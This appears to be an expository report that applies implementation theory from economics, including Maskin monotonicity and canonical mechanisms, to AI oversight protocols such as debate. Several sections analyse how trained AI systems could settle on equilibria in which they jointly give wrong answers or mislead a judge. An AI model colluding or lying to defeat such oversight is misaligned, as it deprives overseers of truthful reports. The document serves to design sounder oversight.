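# Partial and full implementation in mechanism design, applied to AI oversight protocols

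## What do partial and full implementation mean, and how does an oversight protocol fit the definitions?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for auctions, votes, contracts and similar procedures so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called it the "engineering" side of economic theory. This is difficult because the designer lacks information. A government does not know how much its citizens value a bridge, and an auctioneer does not know which bidder values a painting most. The designer has to write rules that get this information from people who may prefer to misstate it.

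The same rules for an auction or vote can lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, some good by the designer's standard and some bad. Rules partially implement a goal when at least one of these patterns achieves it, and fully implement it when all of them do. In a 1977 working paper, Eric Maskin gave the first general account of when full implementation is possible, and the field that grew from it is called implementation theory.

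Researchers in AI safety face a problem of the same form. They want to supervise AI systems that may come to know more than their supervisors, and several of their proposals are games in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, or one system tries to convince a verifier that its answer is right. The systems can work out an answer that the judge cannot, so the rules have to get them to reveal it. A mathematical guarantee for such a game is called partial implementation if it covers one pattern of play, and full implementation if it covers every pattern.

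### States, outcomes and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it may face. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player.

In implementation theory, the state θ is the set of facts that the right outcome depends on. The outcome x is what the procedure produces. The target rule f, which economists call a social choice function, gives the outcome f(θ) that the designer wants in each state. A mechanism Γ consists of a set of messages for each player and a function g that turns the messages sent, m = (m₁, …, mₙ), into an outcome g(m), together with any rewards the mechanism pays. Player i's payoff from outcome x in state θ is uᵢ(x, θ).

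To predict what the players will do, a theorist needs a solution concept. The most demanding is a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other whatever the opponents do. Many games have none, and the usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium: strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if

uᵢ(g(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), θ) for every player i and every alternative message mᵢ′,

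where m₋ᵢ stands for the messages of everyone except i. An approximate equilibrium allows some slack: no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium the players do not choose at the same time. One commits first, and the other responds optimally to that commitment.

In an example from Maskin's lecture, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 they care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they care mostly about the future. Both consumers know the state, but the authority does not. The authority wants the fuel that each consumer ranks first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

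| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

If the authority asks Alice and Bob for the state, follows them when they agree and tosses a coin between oil and gas when they don't, the procedure fails because it always ends in a coin toss. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1.

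Maskin's alternative lets Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice's best reply to Left is Top, so the only equilibrium gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice and Bob's best reply is Right, so the only equilibrium gives gas. The authority gets the correct fuel in both states without knowing the state beforehand.

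### The two definitions

Write E(Γ, θ) for the set of equilibria of mechanism Γ in state θ, under whichever solution concept is in use.

- Γ *partially implements* f if, in every state θ, at least one m in E(Γ, θ) gives g(m) = f(θ).
- Γ *fully implements* f if, in every state θ, E(Γ, θ) is not empty and every m in it gives g(m) = f(θ).

Without the clause about emptiness, a mechanism with no equilibrium would pass the test. *Market tallies* (2026), a paper on trading with little information, includes the same clause in its definition, and Holden, Kartik and Tercieux distinguish full from partial implementation in the same way. Maskin's energy mechanism meets the definition of full implementation.

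The meaning of "weak implementation" varies across the literature. *Market tallies* uses it for what this report calls partial implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, use it for a mechanism whose equilibria all give acceptable outcomes, although some acceptable outcomes may never arise. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, uses "partial" and "weak" as synonyms. When each state has exactly one acceptable outcome, as when a question has one true answer, Maskin and Sjostrom's weak implementation is the same as full implementation.

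### What the revelation principle leaves open

Much of mechanism design rests on the revelation principle. By this principle, if a mechanism has an equilibrium that achieves a rule, then a mechanism that only asks players for their private information also achieves it, in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth. Economists call a player's private information its type, and they call a mechanism that asks only for types a direct mechanism.

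*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives a short proof of the revelation principle. The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which a player of type t sends the message s(t). In a new mechanism, players report their types instead, and the mechanism converts each report into the message the equilibrium strategy prescribes for that type, then applies the original rules. A player of type t who reports t′ gets what it would have got by sending s(t′) in the original mechanism. Since s(t) was a best reply there, the player has no reason to lie in the new one.

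The energy example illustrates the construction. If we rename Top and Left "state 1" and Bottom and Right "state 2", Maskin's mechanism becomes one in which both consumers report the state. It differs from the failed procedure only when the reports disagree, in which case the outcome is coal or nuclear power instead of a coin toss.

The proof takes one equilibrium of the old mechanism and reproduces it in the new one. It doesn't rule out other equilibria in either mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a case where the others are easy to see. At least three players know the state, and the designer asks each of them to report it and follows the consensus, ignoring a single dissenter. Everyone reporting the true state is an equilibrium because no player can change the outcome alone, but everyone reporting the same false state is also an equilibrium for the same reason.

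*Market tallies* gives a version of the problem in which the safeguard itself creates the unwanted equilibrium. A mechanism checks the traders' reports against one another and cancels all trade if they fail the check. If they fail in a way that no single trader could repair, every trader gets zero whatever it does alone, so a market without trade is an equilibrium.

Bad equilibria can be much worse than good ones, as a double auction shows. A buyer and a seller name prices simultaneously and trade if the bid exceeds the asking price. With both valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper describes an equilibrium in which they trade whenever the buyer values the good at least 1/4 more than the seller does. This is as efficient as any mechanism can be in this setting if participation is voluntary. The same auction has infinitely many other equilibria,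 and their value ranges from that maximum down to zero. Bad equilibria are a practical concern too. The Academy cites the economist Paul Klemperer's judgement that implicit collusion of this kind has plagued real auctions, including the British electricity market.

In *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), the gap between partial and full implementation is as wide as it can be. A principal who commits in advance to a complete plan for responding to messages can reach her best attainable payoff in the equilibrium she prefers. But every such plan also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information, so her worst-case payoff is no better than if she had asked nobody.

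Adding rules to the direct mechanism can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium and keep the good one. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, for example, modified the double auction so that all its equilibria are efficient in the sense above. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) proves a limit on this approach for players whose types concern only their own preferences. The result uses ex post equilibrium, in which each strategy remains a best reply whatever the other players' types turn out to be. Suppose the direct mechanism for f has a second such equilibrium, in which a player of type t reports some other type δ(t), and the outcomes differ from what f prescribes. Then every mechanism that achieves f in ex post equilibrium also has the unwanted equilibrium, in which each player of type t acts as type δ(t) would have acted. Extra messages do not give a player a reason to deviate, because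 acting on its true type was already at least as good as sending any of them. When the others lie, acting on the false type is at least as good as acting on the true one.

Maskin and Sjostrom note that researchers worry much less about multiple equilibria when players have dominant strategies, because a player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

### Oversight protocols as mechanisms

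*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines an oversight protocol as an interaction between one or more provers, which are the stronger AI systems, and a verifier. They exchange messages on a fixed schedule, and then the verifier outputs a yes-or-no decision. The parts of the protocol correspond to those of a mechanism as follows.

| Mechanism | Oversight protocol |
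|---|---|
| State θ | The question together with its true answer |
| Players | The AI systems that answer, argue or object |
| Messages | Answers, arguments, objections |
| Outcome x | The verdict |
| Target rule f | For each question, its true answer |
| Function g | The judge's way of reaching a verdict, and the rule for rewards |
| Payoffs uᵢ | The rewards, if training makes the systems pursue them |

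The entry for g needs a correction. In Maskin's theory, g depends only on the messages, because the designer knows nothing about the state. A judge usually knows something about the state, because it can check a quotation, run a short calculation or recognise a bad argument more often than chance. The verdict and the rewards then depend on the state as well as the messages, so g(m) becomes g(m, θ). *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) also lets rewards depend on the state, modelling an AI agent's reward as a function of its report, its action and the state.

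Debate is the best-known protocol. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which case is more compelling. The idea is that a judge who could never check a whole argument may be able to check the one step on which the debaters disagree.

A later version by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes this precise, and Holland and colleagues set it out in full. System A claims that a long computation, some of whose steps call for human judgement, outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. A works through the computation step by step, stating a probability for each result. System B can stop the process at any step to object. The judge then samples that step alone repeatedly, compares the average with A's stated probability, and rules for A or B. If B never objects, the last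 line of A's computation is the verdict.

A prover–verifier game usually has a single prover, which sends the verifier an answer with an argument for it. The verifier then accepts or rejects the answer. The rules reward the verifier for judging correctly and the prover for being convincing. This makes the verifier a player too, rather than a fixed part of g. The outcome can depend heavily on which of the two commits to a strategy first, and Stackelberg equilibrium accounts for that order.

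Computer scientists usually state guarantees for such protocols in terms of completeness and soundness. A protocol is complete if an honest player can get a true claim accepted, and sound if no player can get a false claim accepted against an honest opponent, where there is one. For the debate just described, completeness means that if the claim is true, A has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every strategy of B. This guarantee describes what one player can secure, and further argument is needed to draw conclusions about equilibria from it.

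### Why training makes the set of equilibria matter

The designer of an oversight protocol chooses the questions, the format and the rewards. Training then moves the systems' behaviour towards higher reward, but where it settles also depends on where it started and on what the other systems were doing during training. A theorem that some equilibrium is honest therefore does not show that training will reach it. Maskin and Sjostrom make a similar point about people. They write that a planner cannot freely choose the solution concept that suits the plan, and that in experiments even the labels on the strategies affect what people do. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, asks for mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria, and for work on how varied and stable the equilibria are.

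Partial implementation may be enough. Serrano argues that truth-telling is a focal point, an equilibrium that players converge on because it stands out, and he cites experimental evidence that people can learn to play such equilibria. AI systems that are already inclined to answer truthfully when training starts may well stay near the honest equilibrium. But this is an empirical assumption about the starting point, and the mathematics of the mechanism does not support it.

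Recent theory on AI agents mostly relies on partial implementation. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) adopts it explicitly, requiring only that at least one equilibrium support the desired outcome. Bergemann and colleagues call robust full implementation important and leave it to future work, although one of their examples goes further. In that example, a weak monitor picks a stronger system's reward schedule from a menu, which they design so that the monitor's best choice and the system's best action are both unique.

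Bergemann and colleagues also raise a difficulty for both kinds of implementation. Training produces preferences that may differ from the rewards, and nobody can yet determine those preferences by examining the model. Treating rewards as payoffs, as in the example below, is therefore an assumption.

### An example with two answerers

This example is the reference's own calculation, not a published result. Two AI systems both know whether a statement is true, and each answers True or False. If they agree, their common answer is the verdict and each receives a reward of a. If they disagree, a judge picks the correct answer with probability p > 1/2. The system whose answer is picked receives 1 and the other receives −1.

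In a disagreement the system with the right answer expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and the other expects 1 − 2p. The expected rewards are these, with the first system's reward first:

| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First system right | a, a | 2p − 1, 1 − 2p |
| First system wrong | 1 − 2p, 2p − 1 | a, a |

If both systems give the wrong answer, each receives a. A system that switches alone to the right answer has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so agreeing on the wrong answer is an equilibrium exactly when a ≥ 2p − 1.

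Suppose p = 0.7, so that 2p − 1 = 0.4, and let a = 0.5. A designer might choose a positive a because agreement between two systems looks like evidence that both are right. Both systems being right is an equilibrium in which each gets 0.5, since a system that switched alone would get −0.4. Both being wrong is also an equilibrium with the same payoff, since a system that switched alone would get 0.4.

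There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the systems choose at random. Let q be the probability that the other system answers correctly. The right answer then earns 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.1q, and the wrong one earns −0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.9q. These are equal at q = 0.1, so each system gives the right answer one time in ten, and the verdict is correct with probability 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.136. For any q above 0.1 the right answer earns more, so in this instance only systems that start out answering wrongly nearly all the time have a reason to continue. The protocol partially, but not fully, implements the true verdict.

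If a is lowered to 0.3, the bad equilibria disappear. Against a system that answers correctly, the right answer earns 0.3 and the wrong one −0.4; against a system that answers incorrectly, the right answer earns 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3. Answering correctly is now a dominant strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both systems to do so. The same holds at a = 0, where the game is zero-sum, as in a debate. But if the penalty for agreement is too large, even partial implementation fails. At a = −0.5, a system facing a correct answer earns more by giving the wrong answer (−0.4) than by agreeing (−0.5), so both answering correctly is no longer an equilibrium. Full implementation holds exactly when a lies strictly between −(2p − 1) and 2p − 1.

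That range depends on the judge, and a real judge is better at some questions than at others. With a = 0.3, the protocol needs p above 0.65. If p drops to 0.6 on harder questions, agreement on the wrong answer is again an equilibrium for those questions. The protocol then no longer achieves full implementation, because the definition covers every state. Setting a = 0 works for any p above 1/2.

Two systems that agree on the wrong answer can be in an approximate equilibrium even when they are not in an exact one. At p = 0.7 and a = 0.3, each system would gain only 0.1 by switching, so the pair is in an approximate equilibrium for any ε of 0.1 or more. At a = 0, the gain from switching is 0.4.

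## Which rules can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium?

In the example with two answerers, the designer got full implementation by adjusting one reward. Maskin asked more generally which target rules have a mechanism that fully implements them. In his setting, which economists call complete information, every player knows the state but the designer does not.

Partial implementation is easy in this setting. Palfrey (1995), a survey also titled *Implementation Theory*, shows that with three or more players, a mechanism that follows the consensus partially implements every target rule. Full implementation is harder because it also requires removing the equilibria in which everyone tells the same lie.

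Maskin worked on the problem as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge. According to Corona Ramon (2016), he concluded after nearly a year that the key was a condition called monotonicity, which he had in a rather complicated form until his friend Karl Vind suggested a simplification. He didn't publish the 1977 working paper until 1999, as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*. The original version lacked a complete proof of one of its two main theorems, and Maskin and Sjostrom credit other economists with the first rigorous proofs, between 1986 and 1988.

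### Maskin monotonicity

The condition concerns what happens to the right outcome when the state changes. Write Lᵢ(a, θ) for the set of outcomes that player i likes no better than a in state θ:

Lᵢ(a, θ) = {b : uᵢ(b, θ) ≤ uᵢ(a, θ)}.

Economists call this the lower contour set of a. If Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′), everything that was no better than a for player i in state θ is still no better in state θ′, so a has not fallen in i's ranking. A target rule f is Maskin monotonic if, for every pair of states θ and θ′,

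f(θ) = a and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i together imply f(θ′) = a.

In words, if a rule selects an outcome in one state, and that outcome doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes, the rule must still select it. Every rule that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium has this property. To see why, suppose that the mechanism Γ fully implements f, that f(θ) = a, and that a doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′.

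1. Since Γ implements f, there is an equilibrium m in state θ with g(m) = a.
2. Consider the outcomes that player i can reach from m by changing its own message alone. Since m is an equilibrium in θ, player i likes none of them better than a, so they all lie in Lᵢ(a, θ).
3. By assumption Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′), so they all lie in Lᵢ(a, θ′) too.
4. Hence no player gains by deviating from m in state θ′ either, and m is an equilibrium there, again with outcome a.
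5. Under full implementation every equilibrium in θ′ gives f(θ′), so f(θ′) = a.

Only the last step relies on the requirement that every equilibrium produce an outcome f selects. A mechanism that only partially implements f could have m as a bad equilibrium in θ′ alongside a good one.

The condition is easier to use in its contrapositive form. If f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), there must be some player i and some outcome x such that i likes x no better than f(θ) in state θ but strictly better in state θ′. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) calls this player a whistle-blower and x a test allocation. In Maskin's energy example, oil stops being the right fuel when the state changes from 1 to 2. Alice can then be the whistle-blower, with nuclear power as the test allocation, because it is her last choice in state 1 and her first in state 2. When the state changes from 2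 to 1, Bob can be the whistle-blower, again with nuclear power, because he ranks it below gas in state 2 and above gas in state 1.

If nobody's ranking differs between two states, there is no whistle-blower and the outcome must be the same in both. This is a serious problem when debaters want to win whatever the truth is. But between its second and fourth steps, the proof also assumes that a deviation leads to the same outcome in both states, and oversight protocols can change this. If g depends on the state as well as the messages, the same lie may succeed in one state and fail in the other, and the theorem in this form no longer applies.

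### Solomon's judgement

Two women came before King Solomon, each claiming to be the mother of the same child. He ordered his servants to cut the child in two. One woman begged him to give the child to the other, who told him to go ahead and cut. Solomon gave the child to the woman who had begged. The Conversation calls the story the first reported instance of implementation theory.

The women, here called Anna and Beth, each most want to have the child. From what they say in the story, the true mother would rather the other woman have him than see him die, and the false mother prefers the opposite.

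| Rank | Anna, if Anna is the mother | Beth, if Anna is the mother | Anna, if Beth is the mother | Beth, if Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna has him | Beth has him | Anna has him | Beth has him |
| 2 | Beth has him | he dies | he dies | Anna has him |
| 3 | he dies | Anna has him | Beth has him | he dies |

Solomon's target rule gives the child to his mother. If Anna is the mother, the rule selects "Anna has him". If Beth is the mother instead, that outcome stays at the top of Anna's ranking and rises from last to second in Beth's. Since it has fallen in nobody's ranking, monotonicity would require that Anna still have the child, but the rule gives him to Beth. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, so no mechanism with these three outcomes fully implements it in Nash equilibrium.

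When Anna is the mother, Beth's worst outcome is that Anna gets the child. An equilibrium with that outcome can therefore exist only if Anna sends a message that gets her the child whatever Beth says. If Anna sends the same message when Beth is the mother, Beth still can't change the outcome.

Solomon himself succeeded because the false mother didn't think ahead. Andolfatto (2009) points out that a cleverer woman would have copied the true mother's plea.

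Many ordinary voting rules also fail the condition. Maskin and Sjostrom name plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Plurality rule fails in this invented example with seven voters. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and two rank them c, b, a. Candidate a wins with three first places. If the last two voters change their ranking to b, c, a, then a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, since those two already ranked it last. But b now wins with four first places.

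Suppose a rule has one right outcome per state and selects at least three different outcomes across the states. If the players may hold any strict ranking of a finite set of outcomes, the rule can be fully implemented only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one player always gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule ever selects. This result does not cover majority rule between two outcomes, which can be fully implemented when the number of voters is odd. A yes-or-no verdict also involves only two outcomes, but majority rule selects the verdict most players want, which may not be the true one.

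### No veto power and the sufficiency theorem

Monotonicity alone is not quite enough for full implementation, so Maskin added a second condition, no veto power. It requires an outcome to be right in a state whenever all players except possibly one rank it first in that state. His theorem is that with three or more players, every rule that satisfies both conditions can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium.

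No veto power usually imposes no restriction in economic applications. Two people who both want more goods never agree on the best way to divide them, so the case that the condition covers never arises. But the condition can be demanding for a rule that must select the true verdict. Suppose three AI systems report on whether a piece of code is safe, and two of them want the verdict "safe" whatever the facts. No veto power then requires the verdict "safe" even if the code is unsafe. A designer can avoid this conflict by counting the rewards as part of the outcome and arranging them so that no two systems can receive the top reward at once. If the systems care most about reward, no two of them then share a favourite outcome.

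The no-veto-power condition is also stronger than necessary. *Nash Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1990) gives the exact condition for three or more players, and Maskin and Sjostrom explain the idea behind it. An outcome that a single player can reach may be wrong in another state, yet be everyone else's favourite and the best that this player can reach. Nobody would then have a reason to move away from it. When the no-veto-power condition fails, the mechanism has to keep such outcomes out of the player's reach.

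### The canonical mechanism

Maskin's proof constructs one mechanism that works for every rule satisfying the two conditions. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, each player announces an outcome, a state and an integer from 1 to n. The designer then sorts the announcements into three cases.

- If all players announce the same outcome a and the same state θ, and a is right in θ, the outcome is a.
- If all players but one announce the same a and θ, the designer looks at the outcome x that the dissenter j announced. If x lies in Lⱼ(a, θ), the outcome is x. Otherwise it is a.
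- In all other cases, the integers select a winner. The designer adds them up, divides by n, and the remainder picks the player whose announced outcome takes effect.

If a single agent dissents, the designer grants its request only if the request would make it no better off were the others telling the truth. When the consensus is true, a granted request therefore leaves the dissenter no better off, and a refused request leaves the outcome unchanged. No agent gains by dissenting alone, so the true consensus is an equilibrium.

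A false consensus that leads to the wrong outcome cannot be a Nash equilibrium. By monotonicity, there is a whistle-blower, a player who likes some outcome x no better than a in the announced state but strictly better in the true one. This player gains by announcing x, since the request passes the test. A false consensus that leads to the right outcome may be an equilibrium, but it is harmless because full implementation concerns only outcomes.

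The remaining equilibria are those without a consensus. If there is one dissenter, any other player could also break away, which would bring the integers into play, and choose an integer that makes it win. In equilibrium no player can gain by doing this, so everyone except possibly the dissenter must already have its favourite outcome, and by no veto power that outcome is right. The same argument applies when the integers are already in play, since each player could make itself the winner.

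Maskin's energy example, with an invented third consumer named Carol, shows how the mechanism works. Carol's favourite fuel is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. No two consumers share a favourite in either state, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically. Suppose the true state is 2 but all three announce oil and state 1. Alice dissents and asks for nuclear power. The designer grants it because it is her last choice in state 1, and she gains because it is her first choice in state 2. Now suppose the announcements are the same but the true state is 1. If Alice asks for gas, the designer refuses because she ranks gas above oil in state 1, and the outcome remains oil.

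Alice's successful challenge in this example leads to nuclear power, even though gas is the right fuel in state 2. The challenge only makes the false consensus unstable, and the theory relies on the players reaching equilibrium, where no such challenge occurs. Researchers who study safe implementation try to limit the damage that deviations can do.

The mechanism also needs a lot of communication, because each player describes everyone's preferences. Saijo's *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem* shows that each player only needs to report its own preferences, one neighbour's preferences, an outcome and an integer. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic, and that in applications one would look for much simpler ones.

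### Why two players are harder

With three or more players, a majority of the reports identifies a single dissenter, but when two players disagree there is no majority. If player 1 reports θ and player 2 reports θ′, the designer cannot tell whether the state is θ′ and player 1 is lying, or the state is θ and player 2 is lying.

The designer must therefore choose one outcome b for this conflict that deters both possible liars:

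u₁(b, θ′) ≤ u₁(f(θ′), θ′) and u₂(b, θ) ≤ u₂(f(θ), θ).

Without such an outcome, truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium in both states, so even partial implementation fails. In Maskin's original energy example, which has only Alice and Bob, coal and nuclear power serve this purpose. If Alice sends the message for state 1 and Bob sends the message for state 2, the outcome is coal, which Alice likes less than gas in state 2 and Bob likes less than oil in state 1.

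Solomon's rule cannot be even partially implemented between the two women, because no outcome works when both claim the child. To deter Anna from lying when Beth is the mother, the outcome must be no better for Anna than Beth getting the child. That is already Anna's worst outcome, so Beth must get the child. By the same reasoning, Anna must get the child to deter Beth from lying when Anna is the mother. These requirements contradict each other. If two neighbours also knew who the mother was, Solomon could follow the consensus of the four and ignore a lone dissenter, and telling the truth would be an equilibrium. Full implementation would still fail if the neighbours' own preferences did not depend on who the mother was.

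Suppose there are two players, who may hold any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the rule never selects an outcome when both would prefer another. Then the rule can be fully implemented only if it is dictatorial, by a theorem that Maskin and Sjostrom trace to Maskin, Hurwicz and Schmeidler. The proof first shows that for every outcome a, one of the players must be able to reach a whatever message the other sends. Otherwise, there would be some pair of messages from which neither player could reach a by changing only their own message. That pair would be a bad equilibrium when both players rank a first and the outcome of those messages second. The same player must have this power for every outcome. If one player could always reach a and the other could always reach a different outcome b, there would be no equilibrium when the first ranks a first and the second ranks b first.

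Moore and Repullo also found the exact condition for the two-player case, which they call the leading case for contracts and bargaining. Dutta and Sen (1991), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*, characterised the rules that can be implemented with two players and used the result to find restrictions on preferences under which efficient rules without a dictator are possible. In most economic settings the difficulty disappears, because the designer can punish both players when they disagree, for example by giving both nothing.

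Debate has two players and usually no way to punish both at once, because one debater wins whenever the other loses. When the debaters contradict each other, the judge therefore has to use its own checks to find out who is lying. A protocol with two systems could give both a low reward for disagreeing, but this risks the bad equilibrium in the example with two answerers. A third system would let the designer compare a dissenter with a majority. Maskin's mechanism would still need a system that prefers to dissent when the other two are wrong, and three copies of one model may not include one.

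### Mixed equilibria and the integer game

The argument for the canonical mechanism covers only pure strategies, in which no player randomizes. It can fail in mixed strategies, as the example with three consumers shows (the reference's own calculation). Let the true state be 1, and let each consumer value the four fuels at 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, from most to least preferred. Suppose all three announce state 1, but each names their favourite fuel as the outcome: gas for Alice, nuclear power for Bob and oil for Carol. Each also picks an integer from 1 to 3 with equal probability.

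The integers then determine the winner, and each consumer wins with probability 1/3 whatever integer they pick. Alice's expected payoff is (1 + 0 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.47, since nuclear power is worth nothing to her. If she copied Carol's announcement, Bob would be the lone dissenter, the designer would refuse his request for nuclear power, and Alice would get oil, worth 0.4 to her. If she copied Bob's, the outcome would be nuclear power. Neither change helps her, and the same holds for Bob and Carol, so this is an equilibrium in which the authority gets the right fuel only a third of the time.

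Chen and colleagues argue that a designer who wants a mechanism to withstand small uncertainties cannot ignore mixed equilibria. They point to John Harsanyi's result that a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in nearby games where the players are slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

Maskin and Sjostrom describe a repair from Maskin's 1999 paper. Players may now name any positive integer, and when there is neither a consensus nor a lone dissenter, the player who named the highest integer wins. Each player also submits a plan stating which outcome they would request as the lone dissenter from each consensus the others might announce. A player whose opponents randomize can then prepare the best challenge to each possible consensus and name an integer higher than any the opponents are likely to name. As a result, all mixed equilibria give the right outcome.

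The repair relies on there being no highest integer. Players who disagree about the best outcome each want to name a higher number than the others, so no choice of numbers is stable. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, criticises such constructions as "tail-chasing". They remove bad equilibria by putting the players in a contest that has no equilibrium, so the theory can't be used to predict what the players would do there. Two AI systems trained on such a contest could keep raising their integers without ever settling.

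Jackson also shows how much can depend on this device in undominated strategies, where the designer assumes only that players avoid a strategy if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. With tail-chasing allowed and a basic condition on preferences, any rule can be implemented this way. Without tail-chasing, a rule with one right outcome per state can be implemented only if truth-telling is a dominant strategy, a far stronger requirement. That result does not carry over directly to Nash equilibrium, but Holden and colleagues make the related complaint that the proof that monotonicity suffices in general environments relies on these same constructions.

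### Finite mechanisms

Jackson offered one reply to his own criticism in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms*, written with Palfrey and Srivastava. The paper studies mechanisms without endless chains of ever better strategies and assumes that players use only undominated strategies. The resulting conditions hold in virtually all economic settings. Maskin and Sjostrom find it disturbing that, in the simplest such mechanism, a player's only reason to report its own preferences truthfully is that the other player might use a dominated strategy, which the theory assumes will never happen.

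Chen and colleagues keep Nash equilibrium and cover mixed strategies with a finite mechanism. This requires some restriction on the setting. They cite an example from Jackson with two players and four outcomes, in which the rule is monotonic but every finite mechanism that works in pure strategies also has a bad mixed equilibrium. They assume that the designer can use lotteries and payments, and that a player's utility is the value of the outcome plus the money the player receives. Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can fully implement a rule exactly when the rule is monotonic. The rule no longer has to satisfy the no-veto-power condition, and two players are enough.

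In this mechanism, each player reports its own preferences and also submits a list of everyone's preferences, which amounts to a claim about the state. The designer picks two players i and j at random, takes i's list as the claim, and uses j's report of its own preferences to see whether j would want to challenge it.

If the two lists agree and j has no challenge, the outcome is the one the rule prescribes for the claimed state. Otherwise, the designer usually applies the outcome that best suits j's reported preferences among those a challenger may have, or keeps the claimed outcome if j has no challenge. With a small probability, the designer instead holds a lottery whose prizes depend on what i and j reported about themselves. Chen and colleagues choose the prizes so that each player strictly prefers the ones for its true preferences. A list that describes no possible state leads straight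 to this lottery.

Payments give players an incentive to list preferences truthfully. If the lists of i and j differ about j's preferences, j pays a fine. Player i also pays a fine, unless its list matches what j reported about itself, in which case i receives a payment. The fine exceeds anything a player could gain by changing the outcome.

Because of the lottery, a player strictly prefers to report its own preferences truthfully whenever its report could affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues use this to show that in every equilibrium the players submit the same list and nobody challenges it. If the lists differed or someone challenged one, the players' reports about themselves would be truthful, and the fines would make every list match those reports. All the lists would then describe the true state, and nobody would have anything to challenge, which is a contradiction. If the shared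 list led to the wrong outcome, then by monotonicity a whistle-blower could profit by challenging it. The argument applies to every message that a player sends with positive probability, so it also rules out bad mixed equilibria.

Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. With three or more players, the fines can be arbitrarily small if the rule is monotonic without payments. For AI systems, the payments may be the easiest part to supply, since a developer can assign any reward to any result during training. The lottery is harder, because it works only if the systems' preferences over its prizes reveal the state. Systems that care only about reward have the same preferences in every state, so the lottery gives them no reason to reveal the true one.

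## How can a debate reveal the truth when both debaters want to win whatever the truth is?

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a piece of code is safe. One wins if the verdict is "safe" and the other if it is "unsafe", and each wants to win whatever the code really does. Each debater therefore ranks the verdicts the same way in both states, so the lower contour sets Lᵢ(a, θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ′) are identical. Maskin monotonicity then requires f(θ) = f(θ′) for every pair of states. If the debaters can only talk, a mechanism can fully implement only a rule that gives the same verdict in every state.

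Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, reach the same conclusion without using monotonicity. If the players' preferences and available messages are the same in every state, they face the same game in every state, so the equilibria are the same too. In one of their examples, a personal injury trial, the judge wants the compensation to equal the damage, but the plaintiff always wants more and the defendant always wants less. Extra rewards that depend only on what the players say do not help, because the same statements earn the same rewards in every state.

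Even partial implementation fails for two debaters with exactly opposed interests. This is the reference's own deduction from the standard result that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs. If one equilibrium always leads to "safe", no equilibrium of the same game can always lead to "unsafe". Three players who report by consensus avoid this problem, but they can still agree on a lie.

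Both debaters want to win whatever the truth is, so a debate can reveal the truth only if something other than their preferences varies with it. *Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024) uses the way people choose their answers. Two parties compete for a prize and both can cheat, but the principal knows their choice procedure and can write the instructions to suit it. In a debate, a more obvious candidate is which claims pass the judge's checks.

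### Evidence that exists only in some states

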